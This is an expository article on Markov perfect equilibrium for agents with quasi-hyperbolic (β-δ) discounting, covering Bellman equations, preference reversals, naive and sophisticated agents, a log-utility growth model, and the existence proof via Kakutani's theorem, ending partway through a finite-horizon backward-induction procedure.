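# Markov perfect equilibrium for agents with quasi-hyperbolic discounting

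## Discounting, decision processes and policies that stay optimal

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting models an agent that gives the present extra weight. The agent multiplies an immediate reward by 1, and rewards 1, 2, 3... periods ahead by βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. The factor δ is the ordinary discount between one period and the next, and β, a number between 0 and 1, is an extra discount on all future rewards. Economists have used the model to study saving, procrastination, addiction and job search. Because of the extra discount, the plan the agent judges best today may not be the one it judges best tomorrow. One response treats the agent at each date as a separate player, a "self", who controls only that date's action. A Markov perfect equilibrium is, roughly, a policy that no self gains by departing from as long as the other selves follow it.

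Why Markov perfect equilibrium is useful is easiest to see by starting with ordinary discounting, where it isn't needed.

### Decision processes and policies

The usual setting is the Markov decision process, a model of one agent acting step by step in a world that may be partly random. *Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), a textbook draft on agents that learn from rewards, defines it by a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, a probability P(s'|s,a) that the next state will be s', and a discount factor. The process is finite if S and A are. At each date the agent observes the state, picks an action and collects the reward, and the process moves to the next state with the probabilities given by P. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action (the "Markov property").

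Most of what follows uses a toy process. The agent starts in state B (for "before"), where it earns nothing and can only move to state W. In W it can either take 10, which ends the process, or wait, earning nothing now and moving to state R, where it collects 15 one period later and the process ends. Formally, the process ends by moving to a state where the agent earns nothing forever.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. He and Cevher (2024) compare the main kinds in *Lecture 2 Dynamic Programming*. A history-dependent policy can depend on all past states and actions. A Markov policy can depend only on the current state and the date, so it may prescribe different actions in the same state on different dates. A stationary policy depends only on the current state and is the same at every date. Any of these can be deterministic, selecting one action, or randomised, assigning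 each action a probability. For a stationary policy π, π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s.

These classes differ greatly in size. With 20 states and four actions in each, there are 4²⁰ deterministic stationary policies, about 1.1 trillion. The randomised ones form a continuum, and some history-dependent policies have no finite description. Under ordinary discounting, the agent can plan without searching all of these, which would be infeasible.

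### The Bellman equation

Ordinary, or exponential, discounting is the case β = 1. The weights are 1, δ, δ², δ³..., with δ at least 0 and below 1. The value of a policy π from state s is the expected discounted sum of rewards:

V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + δ r(s₁,a₁) + δ² r(s₂,a₂) + ... ], starting from s₀ = s and following π.

For a stationary policy this sum has a recursive form, because everything after the first reward is just the value of the next state, one period off:

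V^π(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + δ Σ P(s'|s,a) V^π(s') ].

With δ = 0.8, a policy that takes the 10 in W has V^π(W) = 10, while one that waits has V^π(W) = 0.8 × 15 = 12.

Now let V⋆(s) be the most that any policy whatever can achieve from s, history-dependent and randomised ones included. The Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, ties these best values together:

V⋆(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + δ Σ P(s'|s,a) V⋆(s') ].

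Solving the toy process backwards gives V⋆(R) = 15, V⋆(W) = max(10, 12) = 12 and V⋆(B) = 0.8 × 12 = 9.6. Most processes loop back on themselves and have no last state to start from, but the equation still has exactly one solution. Putting any guess at the values into the right-hand side gives a new guess. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, the new ones differ by at most δd. Repeating the step therefore makes all guesses converge to the same values, and the error after k rounds is at most δᵏ times the initial error. With δ = 0.8, 21 rounds are enough to cut the error to below a hundredth of its initial size.

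Given V⋆, the agent can obtain a policy by choosing, in each state, an action that attains the maximum. This policy is deterministic, stationary and optimal from every state. *The Fundamental Theorem*, a set of lecture notes, is named after this result.

Because of the Markov property, the agent gains nothing by remembering the history. Once the process reaches s', any way of acting that the agent might adopt after a particular history is also a policy it could have adopted had it started in s'. Agarwal and colleagues make this precise and conclude that the best the agent can do from date 1 on is worth δV⋆(s') at date 0, whichever path led there. The date doesn't matter either, because the horizon is infinite and the problem ahead from a given state is the same at date 100 as at date 0.

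Randomising cannot help either. The payoff from a randomised choice is an average of the payoffs from the actions in it, and an average never exceeds the largest of its terms. (Here the future is worth V⋆ whatever the agent does in W today, and that is exactly what will fail later on.)

A single stationary policy can be best from every state, so the agent need not do worse from one state to do better from another. The argument in *The Fundamental Theorem* starts from the best value that stationary policies can reach in each state. Suppose the agent makes the maximising choice for one step and then receives those values. It does at least as well in every state as if it had received those values immediately. The same is true for two steps, or three, because transition probabilities are never negative, so a gain in one state cannot cause a loss in another. In the limit the agent always makes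 the maximising choice, so the maximising policy is at least as good as every stationary policy in every state.

### Dynamic consistency

A policy is dynamically consistent if the agent would still choose it when reconsidering it at any later date and in any state. An optimal policy under exponential discounting is dynamically consistent. A reward at date t + k has weight δᵗ⁺ᵏ when evaluated at date 0 and δᵏ when evaluated at date t. The two weights differ by the factor δᵗ, which is the same for every reward from date t on, so the agent ranks the remaining options the same way at both dates. *Value Maximization under Stochastic Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (2024) describes the decision maker as making the same trade-off between two periods whenever they consider it.

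Optimality from every state matters here too. A policy could be optimal from B and still prescribe a bad action in a state that it never reaches from B. If the agent somehow landed in that state, it would want to revise the policy. The policy that solves the Bellman equation avoids this problem because it is optimal from every state.

### An extra discount on everything after now

People don't seem to behave like this. *Reinforcement Learning with Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (Eshwar, Motwani and colleagues, 2024) cites the economist Richard Thaler's example that most people would rather have one apple today than two tomorrow, but would rather have two apples in 51 days than one in 50. No exponential discounter can have both preferences, since the second choice is just the first delayed by 50 days.

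The β-δ weights allow preference reversals with a single extra parameter. With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.8, the weights are 1, 0.4, 0.32, 0.256 and so on. Suppose the agent can have 10 at one date or 15 a period later. If the earlier date is now, the agent takes the 10, because the 15 is worth only 6 today. If the earlier date is one period away, the agent prefers to wait for the 15, which is worth 4.8 today, while the 10 is worth 4. Once that date arrives, the agent takes the 10 after all.

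| Discounting | Earlier date | Worth of the 10 | Worth of the 15 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5, δ = 0.8 | now | 10 | 6 | the 10 |
| β = 0.5, δ = 0.8 | next period | 4 | 4.8 | the 15 |
| δ = 0.8 only | now | 10 | 12 | the 15 |
| δ = 0.8 only | next period | 8 | 9.6 | the 15 |

Unlike the exponential agent, the present-biased agent changes its mind. In the toy process, it plans in B to wait for the 15, but a period later, in W, it takes the 10. It has learned nothing in between, and only the date has changed.

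A reversal occurs whenever the ratio of the smaller reward to the larger lies between βδ, the discount factor between now and the next period, and δ, the discount factor between any two neighbouring periods after that. Here the ratio is two thirds, which lies between βδ = 0.4 and δ = 0.8. Thaler's apples, with a ratio of one half, meet this condition if βδ is below 0.5 and δ is above it. For a period as short as a day, δ should be very close to 1, so β would have to be below about a half.

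The β-δ weights are a crude approximation of hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward n periods ahead the weight (1 + κ₁n)^(−κ₂/κ₁), for positive constants κ₁ and κ₂. If both constants are 1, the weights run 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and the discount from each period to the next is milder than the one before it. With β-δ weights, the discount becomes milder only once, after the first step. Everything from the next period on is then an ordinary exponential problem, which makes the mathematics manageable. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) credits the economist David Laibson with introducing the β-δ weights, though Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak had already used them in 1968.

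### Two value functions, and a warning about letters

With β below 1 the Bellman recursion breaks down. Write U₀ for the agent's payoff as of today and U₁ for its payoff as of tomorrow, along the same stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂... Then

U₀ = r₀ + δU₁ − (1 − β)δr₁.

The last term corrects for the different weights the two selves give r₁. Tomorrow's self counts r₁ in full because the reward is immediate, while today's self gives it only the weight βδ. In the toy process, suppose the plan is to accept the 10 in W. The self in W values this plan at 10, and multiplying by δ gives 8. The self in B values it at only 4, and the correction, 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4, accounts for the difference. *Teaching Precommitted Agents* (Eshwar, 2025) uses this relation to compute the payoff of a given policy. The relation is less useful for finding an optimal policy, because today's self and tomorrow's self maximise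 different quantities.

The way round this is to keep two functions. The continuation value V^π(s) is the expected sum of rewards from s under policy π, discounted by δ alone. It is the function defined above, and it obeys the ordinary recursion. The current-self payoff is what a self gets from taking action a in state s if all later selves follow π:

Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + βδ Σ P(s'|s,a) V^π(s').

So β enters only once, between the current reward and all later ones. Equivalently, Q^π(s,a) = (1 − β) r(s,a) + β [ r(s,a) + δ Σ P(s'|s,a) V^π(s') ]. The current self's payoff is a weighted average of the payoff to an agent that counts only today's reward, with weight 1 − β, and the payoff to an exponential discounter, with weight β. In W, with β = 0.5, waiting is worth 0 to the first agent and 12 to the second, so it is worth 6 to the current self.

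From here on, β, δ, V^π and Q^π keep these meanings, and results from papers with other notation appear in these letters. Readers who go to the papers should check the notation first. Blackwell (1962), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, wrote β for the ordinary discount factor, which is δ here. Agarwal and colleagues write γ for δ, and their Q^π has no present bias in it. Eshwar and colleagues write σ for β and γ for δ, as does Eshwar in his own paper, where V with the superscripts σ and γ is the current self's whole payoff, not the continuation value. Papers that write α for the present-bias factor and β for the long-run one are the most likely to mislead, because "small β" in them means heavy long-run discounting, not strong present bias.

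### Equilibrium

The remaining tools come from game theory. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. *Reinforcement Learning in Economics and Finance* (2020) describes it as a set of policies in which each player's policy is a best response to the others.

Nash equilibrium does not require strategies to be optimal in situations that never arise in play, so it can allow empty threats. Suppose a firm threatens to cut its prices sharply if a rival enters its market, and the rival believes it and stays out. Neither firm gains by changing its strategy alone, so this can be a Nash equilibrium even if the price cut would hurt the first firm so much that it would never follow through.

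A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules such cases out. It requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, meaning from every point the game could reach, whether or not play gets there. The firm's vow fails this requirement because, once the rival has entered, the firm does better by leaving its prices alone. The corresponding requirement in a decision process is that a policy be optimal from every state.

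Equilibrium is relevant even to a decision process with one agent, because the agent's preferences can change as it moves between states. With β = 0.5, the agent ranks the same two outcomes in opposite orders in B and in W, and it can choose between them only in W.

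## 1955 to 1968: from changing tastes to a game between selves

Suppose the present-biased agent in B can either move to W as before or take 4.5 at once, which ends the process. In B, the plan to wait for the 15 is worth 4.8, so an agent that expects to follow this plan moves to W. Once there, it takes the 10 instead, which was worth only 4 when viewed from B, less than the 4.5 it turned down. An agent that foresees its change of mind takes the 4.5. In B, it would pay up to 0.3, the difference between 4.8 and 4.5, for a device that forced it to wait once in W.

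### Strotz's three responses

The economist Robert Strotz described all of these responses in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956), the paper that opened the subject. He considered a person with a fixed stock to consume over a span of time. At date τ, this person weights the utility of consumption at date t by λ(t − τ), which depends on how far away t is. Strotz contrasted this with caring about the calendar date, using the example of drinking champagne on September 26. If the person values that day because it is his birthday, its weight stays the same as it approaches. If the weight depends on how far away the day is, it probably rises.

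The best plan as of date τ spreads the stock so that λ(t − τ) times the marginal utility of consumption (the gain from consuming a little more) is equal at all future dates t. As time passes, the person discounts from a later date, and the old plan generally stops meeting this condition. Strotz showed that exponential discounting, λ(t) = δᵗ, is the only kind under which every such plan still meets it.

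Strotz called a person who doesn't notice the problem a "spendthrift". Such a person makes a new best plan at every date and carries out only its beginning. A person who does notice may "precommit" by removing future options or attaching a penalty to them. His examples were Christmas clubs, which helped people save but paid little interest, and his own choice to receive his salary over twelve months instead of nine, which meant giving up interest he could have used. These are anecdotes, and a Christmas club may also appeal to people for its convenience. Strotz was puzzled that people don't bind themselves more often. He attributed this to uncertainty, because people who don't know their future tastes and opportunities will also give something up to keep their options open.

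A person who sees the problem but cannot bind their future choices can still engage in "consistent planning", which means choosing the best plan among those they would not later abandon. Economists still use this idea, but not Strotz's formula for finding the plan.

### Pollak's correction

To find the consistent plan, Strotz let the person control consumption over a short interval, held consumption before and after it fixed, and then shrank the interval to zero. Fixing consumption outside the interval also fixes the total inside it, so the person can only choose how to spread that total over the interval. As the interval shrinks, only the slope of λ at distance zero matters for this choice. Strotz concluded that the consistent planner acts like an exponential discounter whose discount function has the same value and slope as λ at distance zero. But the calculation rules out consuming more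 now and leaving less for later, which is the choice that causes the inconsistency.

Robert Pollak criticised this solution in *Consistent Planning* (1968). According to Jose Encarnacion, who later proposed a simpler repair, Strotz apparently accepted the criticism. The remedy is to let each self choose how much to consume, knowing how later selves will respond to what it leaves them. With a finite number of dates, this means working backwards. The last self consumes whatever remains, the previous self chooses with that in mind, and so on to the present.

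Strotz had come close to this in a footnote, where he mentioned a discrete-time version in which each self chooses only its own period's consumption. Economists went on to use that version, though Strotz thought it "more complex and less fruitful in its implications".

The correction takes more care in continuous time, where there is no next self because between any two moments there is always a third. Ekeland and Lazrak (2008), in *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent*, kept the short interval, but outside it they held fixed the rule by which later selves choose consumption as a function of the capital they inherit, whereas Strotz held fixed the amounts they consume. If the current self consumes more, its successors inherit less and adjust, so the current self has to take that into account.

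Borissov, Pakhnin and Wendner (2021), in *The Neoclassical Growth Model with Time-Inconsistent Decision Making and Perfect Foresight*, credit Pollak with the distinction between a naive agent, which is unaware that its preferences will change, and a sophisticated agent, which knows that they will. Neither can bind itself to a future choice. An agent that can is called a committed agent.

### Generations as players

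Strotz had written that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals", and he compared the problem to that of a family of brothers in which, each year, the oldest decides how to divide the income from an estate and then dies. The brother in charge may give his favourites extra now, because he knows that they will be out of favour later.

Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, turned this sort of comparison into a formal game. The players are successive generations, each deciding how much of its income to save for the next. The β-δ weights first appear here, applied to a generation's own consumption, its children's, its grandchildren's and so on. With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the first three weights are 1, 0.45 and 0.405, so parents value their grandchildren's consumption almost as much as their children's. But the children, once grown,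 give their own consumption a weight of 1 and their children's 0.45. Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders (2015) describe this present bias as a natural consequence of parents' imperfect altruism.

The weights can also be given a moral interpretation. The economist Kenneth Arrow revived the Phelps-Pollak view in a lecture on discounting, assuming that generations know they ought to treat all generations equally but do not feel obliged to sacrifice themselves completely to that duty.

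Phelps and Pollak treated a path of saving as a Nash equilibrium between generations. The same game describes one person over time if the generations are replaced with that person's successive selves.

### An equilibrium by guess and verify

A small growth model shows how to find such an equilibrium. Capital k yields output k^θ, with θ between 0 and 1, and production uses up all the capital. The self consumes part of the output, c, for a reward of log c, and leaves the rest as the next period's capital, k'. There is no randomness. The state is k, and the action is k'.

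Start with a guess: every later self saves the same share s of its output, however much capital it inherits. The continuation value then satisfies

V(k) = log((1 − s)k^θ) + δV(s k^θ).

Try the form V(k) = a + b log k, where a and b are constants. Substituting gives

a + b log k = log(1 − s) + θ log k + δa + δb log s + δθb log k.

This holds at every k only if the coefficients of log k are equal on both sides, so b = θ + δθb, which gives b = θ/(1 − δθ). The remaining terms give a = [log(1 − s) + δb log s]/(1 − δ).

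The current self chooses k' to maximise its own payoff,

log(k^θ − k') + βδ(a + b log k').

Saving slightly more costs 1/(k^θ − k') per unit in utility today and brings βδb/k' per unit later. The self saves up to the point where the two are equal, which is where k' is the share βδb/(1 + βδb) of output. Putting in the value of b gives

share saved = βδθ/(1 − δθ + βδθ),

share consumed = (1 − δθ)/(1 − δθ + βδθ).

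These shares don't depend on k, so the current self uses the same kind of rule as the one guessed for the later selves. If s equals the share just found, no self gains by departing from it, and the policy is a stationary Markov perfect equilibrium. Krusell, Kuruşçu and Smith (2001), in *Equilibrium Welfare and Government Policy with Quasi-Geometric Discounting*, give this solution for a planner who cannot bind its future selves.

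With δ = 0.9, θ = 1/3 and β = 0.5, each self consumes 0.7/0.85 = 0.82 of output and saves 0.18. Without present bias (β = 1) it would consume 0.70 and save 0.30.

Backward reasoning leads to the same place. Suppose the world ends at a known date. The last self saves nothing. The self before it saves 13.0% of its output, the one before that 16.3%, then 17.3% and 17.5%, and the figures approach the equilibrium's 17.6% as the end recedes. Krusell and colleagues use this as their reason for selecting this equilibrium from the many that the infinite-horizon game allows. (Whether a consistent plan exists at all outside such convenient cases is a question economists took up in the 1970s.)

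Strotz's formula fails in this model. Its discrete counterpart is to discount by βδ = 0.45 at every step, as an exponential discounter would, which means saving 0.45 × 1/3 = 15% of output. If all the other selves saved 15%, the current self would do best by saving 17.6%, so it would depart from the rule.

Strotz was still right that the agent behaves like some exponential discounter. Borissov and colleagues show that the equivalent discount factor in this model is βδ/(1 − δθ + βδθ), here 0.53. It lies between βδ = 0.45 and δ = 0.9 because the self discounts the next period by βδ but each later period by only a further δ. Someone who saw only the agent's saving could not tell whether the agent was present-biased or just impatient.

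### The committed, naive and sophisticated agents

A committed agent chooses consumption for all dates at once. Today it consumes 0.82 of output, as the equilibrium agent does. Its weights on later dates differ from one another only by powers of δ, so it makes its later selves consume 0.70 of output, as an exponential discounter would.

A naive agent makes the same plan, 0.82 now and 0.70 afterwards, and believes it will follow it. When the next period arrives, it consumes 0.82 again. A sophisticated agent expects its successors to consume 0.82, and it also consumes 0.82 every period. The table shows the consumption of all three agents from a starting output of 1.

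| Date | Committed agent (and what the naive agent expects) | Naive and sophisticated agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| long run | 0.38 | 0.35 |

The two paths diverge at date 1, when the agents without commitment consume more. By date 2 these agents have already fallen behind, because they have less capital to produce with.

The naive agent is wrong about how much its later selves will save, yet it acts exactly like the sophisticated agent, which is right. This is because the share s that later selves save affects the constant a in the formula for V but not the slope b, and only the slope affects what an extra unit of saving is worth to the current self. Logarithms turn the proportions in which later selves divide their output into separate added terms, which the current self cannot influence. The naive agent expects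 s = 0.30 and the sophisticated one expects s = 0.18, so they expect different levels of future utility but place the same value on an extra unit of saving.

Pollak had proved that naive and sophisticated agents choose the same plan when they have log utility and consume a fixed stock. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* adds Donaldson and Selden's 1981 result that, when the two agents agree on a plan, it also maximises some utility function that does not change over time.

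With other utility functions, the naive and sophisticated agents save different amounts. Suppose each has a stock of 1 to consume over three dates, again with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9. If utility is the square root of consumption, the naive agent expects its date-1 self to consume 55% of what it inherits, while the sophisticated agent knows that the figure will be 83%. The sophisticated agent leaves 25% of the stock for later, and the naive agent leaves 27%. If utility is −1/c, the sophisticated agent leaves more, 57.0% against 56.7%.

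If a successor divides its inheritance badly, each unit left to it is less useful, which is a reason to leave less. Later dates are also poorer, which is a reason to leave more. With log utility, these two effects cancel exactly. Phelps and Pollak worked out both agents' paths for all power utilities, including the square root and −1/c, and found that the paths coincide in the log case.

Even there, the two agents would behave differently if someone offered to sell them a binding device. At date 0, the sophisticated agent in the growth model would give up about a quarter of that day's consumption to make its later selves save 30%. The naive agent would give up nothing, since it believes its later selves will save that much anyway.

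### Why every self would gain from more saving

The equilibrium is also wasteful by the selves' own standards. Suppose all selves, including the current one, save a slightly larger share than the equilibrium one. The current self's own extra saving costs it almost nothing, because it was already saving the amount that suits it best, and close to a maximum a small change hardly matters. What counts is the effect of the later selves' extra saving, which reaches the current self through the constant a. For a small rise in s, a changes at the rate

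[δb/s − 1/(1 − s)]/(1 − δ).

In equilibrium 1/(1 − s) equals βδb/s, so this becomes

(1 − β)δb/[s(1 − δ)],

which is positive whenever β is below 1. The current self wants its successors to save more than they do, since it values their trade-offs by δ alone, while each of them puts the extra discount β on everything that comes after itself.

With the numbers used so far, raising the common saving share by one percentage point, from 17.6% to 18.6%, is worth as much to the current self as 5% more consumption today. The later selves gain even more, because they also inherit more capital. The best common share for the current self is 28%, and moving to it from 17.6% is worth as much as raising today's consumption by more than a quarter.

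If all the other selves saved 28%, the current self would still do best by saving 17.6%, because b, and therefore the current self's best choice, doesn't depend on what the others save. The situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma among successive selves, except that no self can punish those before it.

This is the inefficiency that Phelps and Pollak found between generations. In their model, output is proportional to capital (θ = 1 here). With log utility and the same β and δ, each generation saves 82% of output (the match with the 0.82 above is a coincidence). The first generation would do best if every generation saved 89%, and its descendants would be better off as well. A law that forced every generation to save somewhat more would therefore benefit all of them, provided that later generations could not repeal it.

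Estimates of the loss can be large. Laibson (1996), in *Hyperbolic Discount Functions, Undersaving, and Savings Policy*, calibrated an economy of quasi-hyperbolic consumers and found that they would give up nine tenths of a year's income for the government to introduce the best revenue-neutral saving incentives. That figure depends on the preferences he assumed and on the government being able to commit to its policy.

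Krusell and colleagues found that markets can recover part of the loss without any law. In their version of the growth model, households rent out their capital and take the rate of return as given, and each household expects its successors to save a constant fraction of any extra wealth. A planner running the whole economy knows that more capital lowers the return, so it expects an extra unit to prompt less saving later. Prompting later saving is part of the reason to save today, so the households save more than the planner, about 27% of output against 17.6% with the numbers above. For any β below 1, every self is better off in the market economy than under the planner, even though the planner has the same preferences as the households.

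## 1973 to 1988: when does a consistent plan exist?

The log-utility growth model has a consistent plan because the continuation value rises smoothly with capital, so each self's payoff has a clear maximum. With other payoffs, a later self may change its behaviour abruptly when it inherits slightly more, and an earlier self may then have no best choice. Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari showed in *On the Existence of a Consistent Course of Action when Tastes are Changing* (1973) that a consistent plan need not exist.

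### Jumps and ties

A simple example with three selves shows what can go wrong. Self 2 receives an amount x between 0 and 1 and either spends it or invests it. It prefers to spend amounts below 0.5 and invest amounts above 0.5, and is indifferent at 0.5. Self 0 can set x or let self 1 set it. Self 0 gets x if self 2 spends and nothing if self 2 invests. Self 1 gets 1 − x if self 2 invests and nothing if self 2 spends. So self 0 wants the largest amount that self 2 will still spend, and self 1 wants the smallest amount that self 2 will still invest.

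Whether selves 0 and 1 have a best choice depends on what self 2 does with exactly 0.5. If self 2 invests it, self 1's best choice is 0.5, but self 0 has none, because setting x at 0.49 beats 0.48, 0.499 beats 0.49, and so on, while 0.5 is worth nothing. If self 2 spends it, self 0 has a best choice but self 1 does not. If self 2 tosses a coin, neither has one. A consistent plan has to cover what each self would do if the choice fell to it, so no consistent plan exists here in which self 2's action depends only on what it has inherited.

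Steven Goldman's *Consistent Plans* (1980) proves that a consistent plan exists for finite horizons. His selves can respond to everything their predecessors did, not only to what they left behind. In the example, self 2 can then spend the 0.5 if self 0 set it and invest it if self 1 set it, and every self has a best choice. The failure requires both a jump in later behaviour and a rule that ignores how the present situation came about.

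Bernheim and Ray (1986), in *On the Existence of Markov-Consistent Plans Under Production Uncertainty*, kept the restriction to rules that depend on the past only through the current state. They proved that when the horizon is finite, even a little smooth randomness in production is enough for a consistent plan to exist. Suppose self 2 receives x plus a small random error with a smooth distribution. The probability that it receives exactly 0.5 is then zero, so its choice there doesn't affect anyone's expected payoff. The expected payoffs of selves 0 and 1 now change gradually with the amount they aim for instead of jumping, and a continuous function on a closed interval always has a maximum.

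Under β-δ weights, selves 0 and 1 could not disagree in quite this way. Relative to date 2, both discount everything after it by δ per period, so both would want the same tie-break. The conflict requires a longer chain of choices. In *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) studied agents who, after any history, have two nearly identical consumption paths such that they would commit to one but later choose the other. They proved that the β-δ model cannot accommodate this if consumption is continuous and there are more than three periods. Their remedy is to use a different model as an approximation, in which the agent has stable preferences but loses utility by resisting temptation. No finite set of observed choices can distinguish the two models.

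These difficulties disappear when there are finitely many options, because a finite set of options always contains a best one. If x has to be a whole number of hundredths, for example, then whatever self 2 does with 0.5, self 0 has a best choice (0.49 or 0.50) and so does self 1 (0.50 or 0.51). An infinite number of dates is still difficult, because there is no last self to start from.

### The definition for a finite process

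Take a finite decision process and a stationary policy π, which may randomise. Write r_π(s) for the expected reward in state s under π, so that r_π(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) r(s,a). Write P_π for the matrix of transition probabilities under π, whose entry in row s and column s' is Σₐ π(a|s) P(s'|s,a). The recursion for the continuation value is then V^π = r_π + δP_π V^π, a set of linear equations with the solution

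V^π = (I − δP_π)⁻¹ r_π,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because it equals the sum I + δP_π + δ²P_π² + ... Each row of P_πᵏ adds up to 1, so each row of the kth term adds up to δᵏ, and the sum converges.

The current-self payoff Q^π(s,a), which is r(s,a) plus βδ times the expected continuation value of the next state, follows from V^π.

The policy π is a stationary Markov perfect equilibrium if, in every state s, every action that π uses with positive probability maximises Q^π(s,a) over the available actions.

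As an example, take a machine that is either good (state G) or worn (state D). In G, the agent can only run it, which earns 4 and wears it out. In D, the agent can repair it, which earns nothing and returns it to G a period later, or make do, which earns 0.8 and leaves it in D. Let β = 0.5 and δ = 0.8.

Suppose all selves repair. Then V^π(G) = 4 + 0.8 V^π(D) and V^π(D) = 0.8 V^π(G), so V^π(G) = 11.11 and V^π(D) = 8.89. A self in D gets 0.4 × 11.11 = 4.44 from repairing and 0.8 + 0.4 × 8.89 = 4.36 from making do. It repairs, so this policy is an equilibrium. Now suppose all selves make do. The values are 7.2 in G and 4 in D, so a self in D gets 2.88 from repairing and 2.4 from making do. It would repair, so this policy is not an equilibrium.

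If making do earned 1.5 instead of 0.8, the equilibrium would change to making do. When every later self makes do, the values are 10 and 7.5, and a self in D gets 4.5 from making do and 4 from repairing. When every later self repairs, a self in D gets 5.06 from making do and 4.44 from repairing, so repairing is not an equilibrium. An exponential discounter with δ = 0.8 would still repair, because in D always repairing is worth 8.89 and always making do is worth 7.5.

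Checking a given policy takes little computation. In a process with 20 states and four actions, it requires solving 20 linear equations for V^π and then computing 80 values of Q^π.

### Why one self in one state is enough

The definition compares single actions in single states, although an agent can depart from a policy in more elaborate ways, such as at several dates or only after certain histories.

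Deviations at several dates are irrelevant because each self acts only once. In the toy process with the 4.5 on offer in B, the self in B values moving to W and then waiting at 4.8, which is more than the 4.5. But this requires the self in W to wait, and that self prefers the 10. Peleg and Yaari built this restriction into their version of Strotz's and Pollak's idea, which *Repeated games with present biased preferences* describes as a strategy immune to one-shot deviations.

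Under exponential discounting, if no single-date departure from a plan is profitable, then no departure lasting several dates is profitable either. Suppose one were. At its last date the agent ranks the remaining options just as it did at the start, so it either gains from the final step or could drop it without loss. Removing steps one by one in this way eventually leaves a single profitable departure. With β below 1, the argument fails at the first removal, because the self in B gains from waiting in W and the self in W loses from it.

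If all later selves follow a stationary policy, a self cannot gain by responding to history. Its rewards and transition probabilities depend only on the state, and so does the behaviour of later selves, so it faces the same problem after any two histories that end in the same state. An equilibrium among stationary policies therefore remains an equilibrium when the selves may use any rule, and it is subgame perfect. A self cannot gain by randomising either, for the same reason as under exponential discounting.

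### The existence proof

Abderrahmane Alj and Alain Haurie proved in *Dynamic Equilibria in Multigeneration Stochastic Games* (1983) that every finite process has a stationary Markov perfect equilibrium. Their model builds on Phelps and Pollak's game between generations and on Lloyd Shapley's stochastic games, in which the players' actions move a process between finitely many states. For a single agent, the proof goes as follows.

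Let Π be the set of all stationary policies, including randomised ones. A policy gives each state a list of probabilities that add up to 1. Any mixture of two policies in Π is also in Π, so Π is convex. It is also closed and bounded.

For each π in Π, let B(π) be the set of best replies to π, meaning the policies that use only actions maximising Q^π(s,a) in each state s. This set is never empty, because there are finitely many actions. It is also convex. A self that chooses action a with probability ρ(a|s) gets Σₐ ρ(a|s) Q^π(s,a), which is linear in its own probabilities because Q^π depends on what later selves do, not on ρ. So if two ways of randomising both reach the maximum, any mixture of them does too.

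Next, V^π has to vary continuously with π. The entries of r_π and P_π are linear in the probabilities, and the inverse of I − δP_π changes continuously with its entries because that matrix is always invertible. One can also bound the change directly. Suppose no reward exceeds M in size, and the probabilities under π and another policy ρ differ by at most ε in total in each state. Subtracting one set of linear equations from the other gives

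V^π − V^ρ = (I − δP_π)⁻¹ [ r_π − r_ρ + δ(P_π − P_ρ)V^ρ ].

The bracket is at most εM/(1 − δ) in size, and the inverse multiplies it by at most 1/(1 − δ), so the two continuation values differ by at most εM/(1 − δ)² in any state. With δ = 0.8, this bound is 25εM. The bound goes to zero with ε, so V^π varies continuously, and so does Q^π, which is built from V^π.

If policies πₙ converge to π, and a best reply ρₙ to each πₙ converges to ρ, then ρ is a best reply to π. In every state, ρₙ does at least as well against πₙ as any single action does, and by continuity these inequalities still hold in the limit.

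These are the conditions of a theorem that Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1941. Suppose a rule assigns to each point of a closed, bounded and convex set a non-empty convex subset of that set, and the assignment is preserved under limits in the sense just described. Then some point belongs to the subset assigned to it. Here that point is a policy π that is a best reply to itself, as the definition requires.

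The argument does not depend on how small β is. The theorem does not give a method for finding an equilibrium, and there may be more than one.

### Why the proof needs randomised policies

The deterministic policies are the corners of Π, and mixing two of them generally gives a policy that is not deterministic. So the set of deterministic policies is not convex, and Kakutani's theorem does not apply to it.

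The simplest case has a real choice in only one state, between two actions. A policy is then a single number p, the probability of the first action. Let g(p) be the difference between what a self gets from the first action and from the second when all later selves use p. By the argument above, g is continuous. If g(0) is zero or negative, always taking the second action is an equilibrium. If g(1) is zero or positive, always taking the first is. Otherwise g(0) is positive and g(1) negative, so g is zero somewhere in between. At that p a self is indifferent, and randomising with probability p is an equilibrium. There is then no deterministic one, since each action is the best reply to later selves who take the other. (A two-state process published in 2021 shows that this can really happen.)

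With present bias, unlike with exponential discounting, the probabilities with which a self chooses between equally good actions matter to other selves. If W offers 6 instead of 10, the self in W is indifferent, because waiting for the 15 is worth 0.4 × 15 = 6. The self in B prefers that the self in W wait. Discounted by δ alone, taking the 6 is worth 6 in W and waiting is worth 12, so the self in B values the two at 2.4 and 4.8. In general, when a self is indifferent between two actions, the one with the smaller immediate reward has the higher continuation value, by (1/β − 1) times the difference in immediate rewards.

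This is also why the first section's proof that guesses at the values converge does not carry over. A tiny change in the guess can switch a self from one action to another that is about equally good for it, making the continuation value jump. Updating two nearby guesses can therefore move them further apart.

### Finite horizons

If the process ends at a known date T, there is no need for a fixed-point theorem, because one can work backwards from the last self, as in the growth model. Set V_{T+1}(s) = 0 for every state. Then, for t = T, T − 1 and so on down to 0, do the following in each state:

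1. Compute Q_t(s,a) = r(s,a) + βδ Σ P(s'|s,a) V_{t+1}(s') for every action.
2. Let π_t(s) be an action that maximises Q_t(s,a).
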